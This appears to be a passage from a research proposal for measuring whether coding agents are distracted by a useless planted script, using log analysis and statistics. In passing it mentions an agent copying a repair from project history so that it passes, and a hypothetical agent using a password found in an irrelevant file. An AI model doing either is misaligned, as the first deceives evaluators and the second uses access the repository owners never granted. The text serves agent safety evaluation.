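The script should contain no instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a study of files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository, found that agents followed such instructions well. With these files present, agents ran more tests and searched and read more files, which raised costs without meaningfully changing their success rate. An instruction in the planted script would therefore test whether the agent obeys it instead of whether the script distracts the agent.

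That result also shows that the new study can't rely on success rates, because an agent could waste many steps on the script and still repair the program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need to read the full record of an agent's actions. An agent that passed, for example, may have copied the repair from the project's history.

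The researchers should ignore the first time an agent opens or runs the script, since the agent can't yet know the script is useless. Any later use would count as distraction. A program can find these cases in the logs, which avoids the disagreements between judging models that Gupta and colleagues measured. The researchers could also use the logs to count how often the agent suspected a test or remarked that the script looked out of place.

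The study should test at least four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and also run each one on the new grid experiment. Otherwise, a difference between the grid and the repositories could be due to the change of model. With 20 runs of each version in each repository, the study needs 5,000 runs per model. If distraction occurs in about 10% of runs and the effect of the name varies by about 10 percentage points between repositories, the margin of error for comparing the two names is about four percentage points.

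Before running anything, the researchers would register a prediction that, without the extra line, the name "fix_helper" will raise the distraction rate by at least five points in at least three of the four models. They would also state how they would interpret the possible results for each model.

| Effect of the name "fix_helper" | Reading |
|---|---|
| +8 points (interval 4 to 12) without the extra line | Supports the prediction |
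| 0 points (−4 to 4) without the extra line | Counts against it |
| +3 points (−1 to 7) without the extra line | Undecided |
| 0 points without the extra line, +8 with it | The instructions explain the distraction |

If both names distracted agents equally often, familiarity would not explain the distraction, though stray files might still waste time. Comparing these runs with runs without a planted script would show whether the distraction made repairs use more resources or caused them to fail. Gupta and colleagues ask for this functional evidence.

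If the grid results predict distraction in the repositories, the models that the key distracts most should also be the ones that the script distracts most. A positive result in the repositories would not be enough to show this. With four models, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so a perfect match would be modest evidence of transfer, and a partial match would be hard to interpret.

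The study would be too small to rule out rare but serious distractions, such as an agent using a password that it finds in an irrelevant file. Suppose an unsafe agent does this once in 1,000 runs and an acceptable one does it once in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, 1,000 runs without a case would multiply the odds that the agent is unsafe by

((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^1,000 ≈ 0.61

Odds of one to one would fall only to about 0.6 to one. The true reduction would be smaller, because the formula assumes independent trials and these runs share 50 repositories.

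If the prediction held, the researchers could report that, across 50 repositories, a useless script distracted most of the tested coding models more when it had a promising name than when it had a dull one. A company would still have to find out how many of its own repositories contain such scripts to estimate how often this happens in its work.
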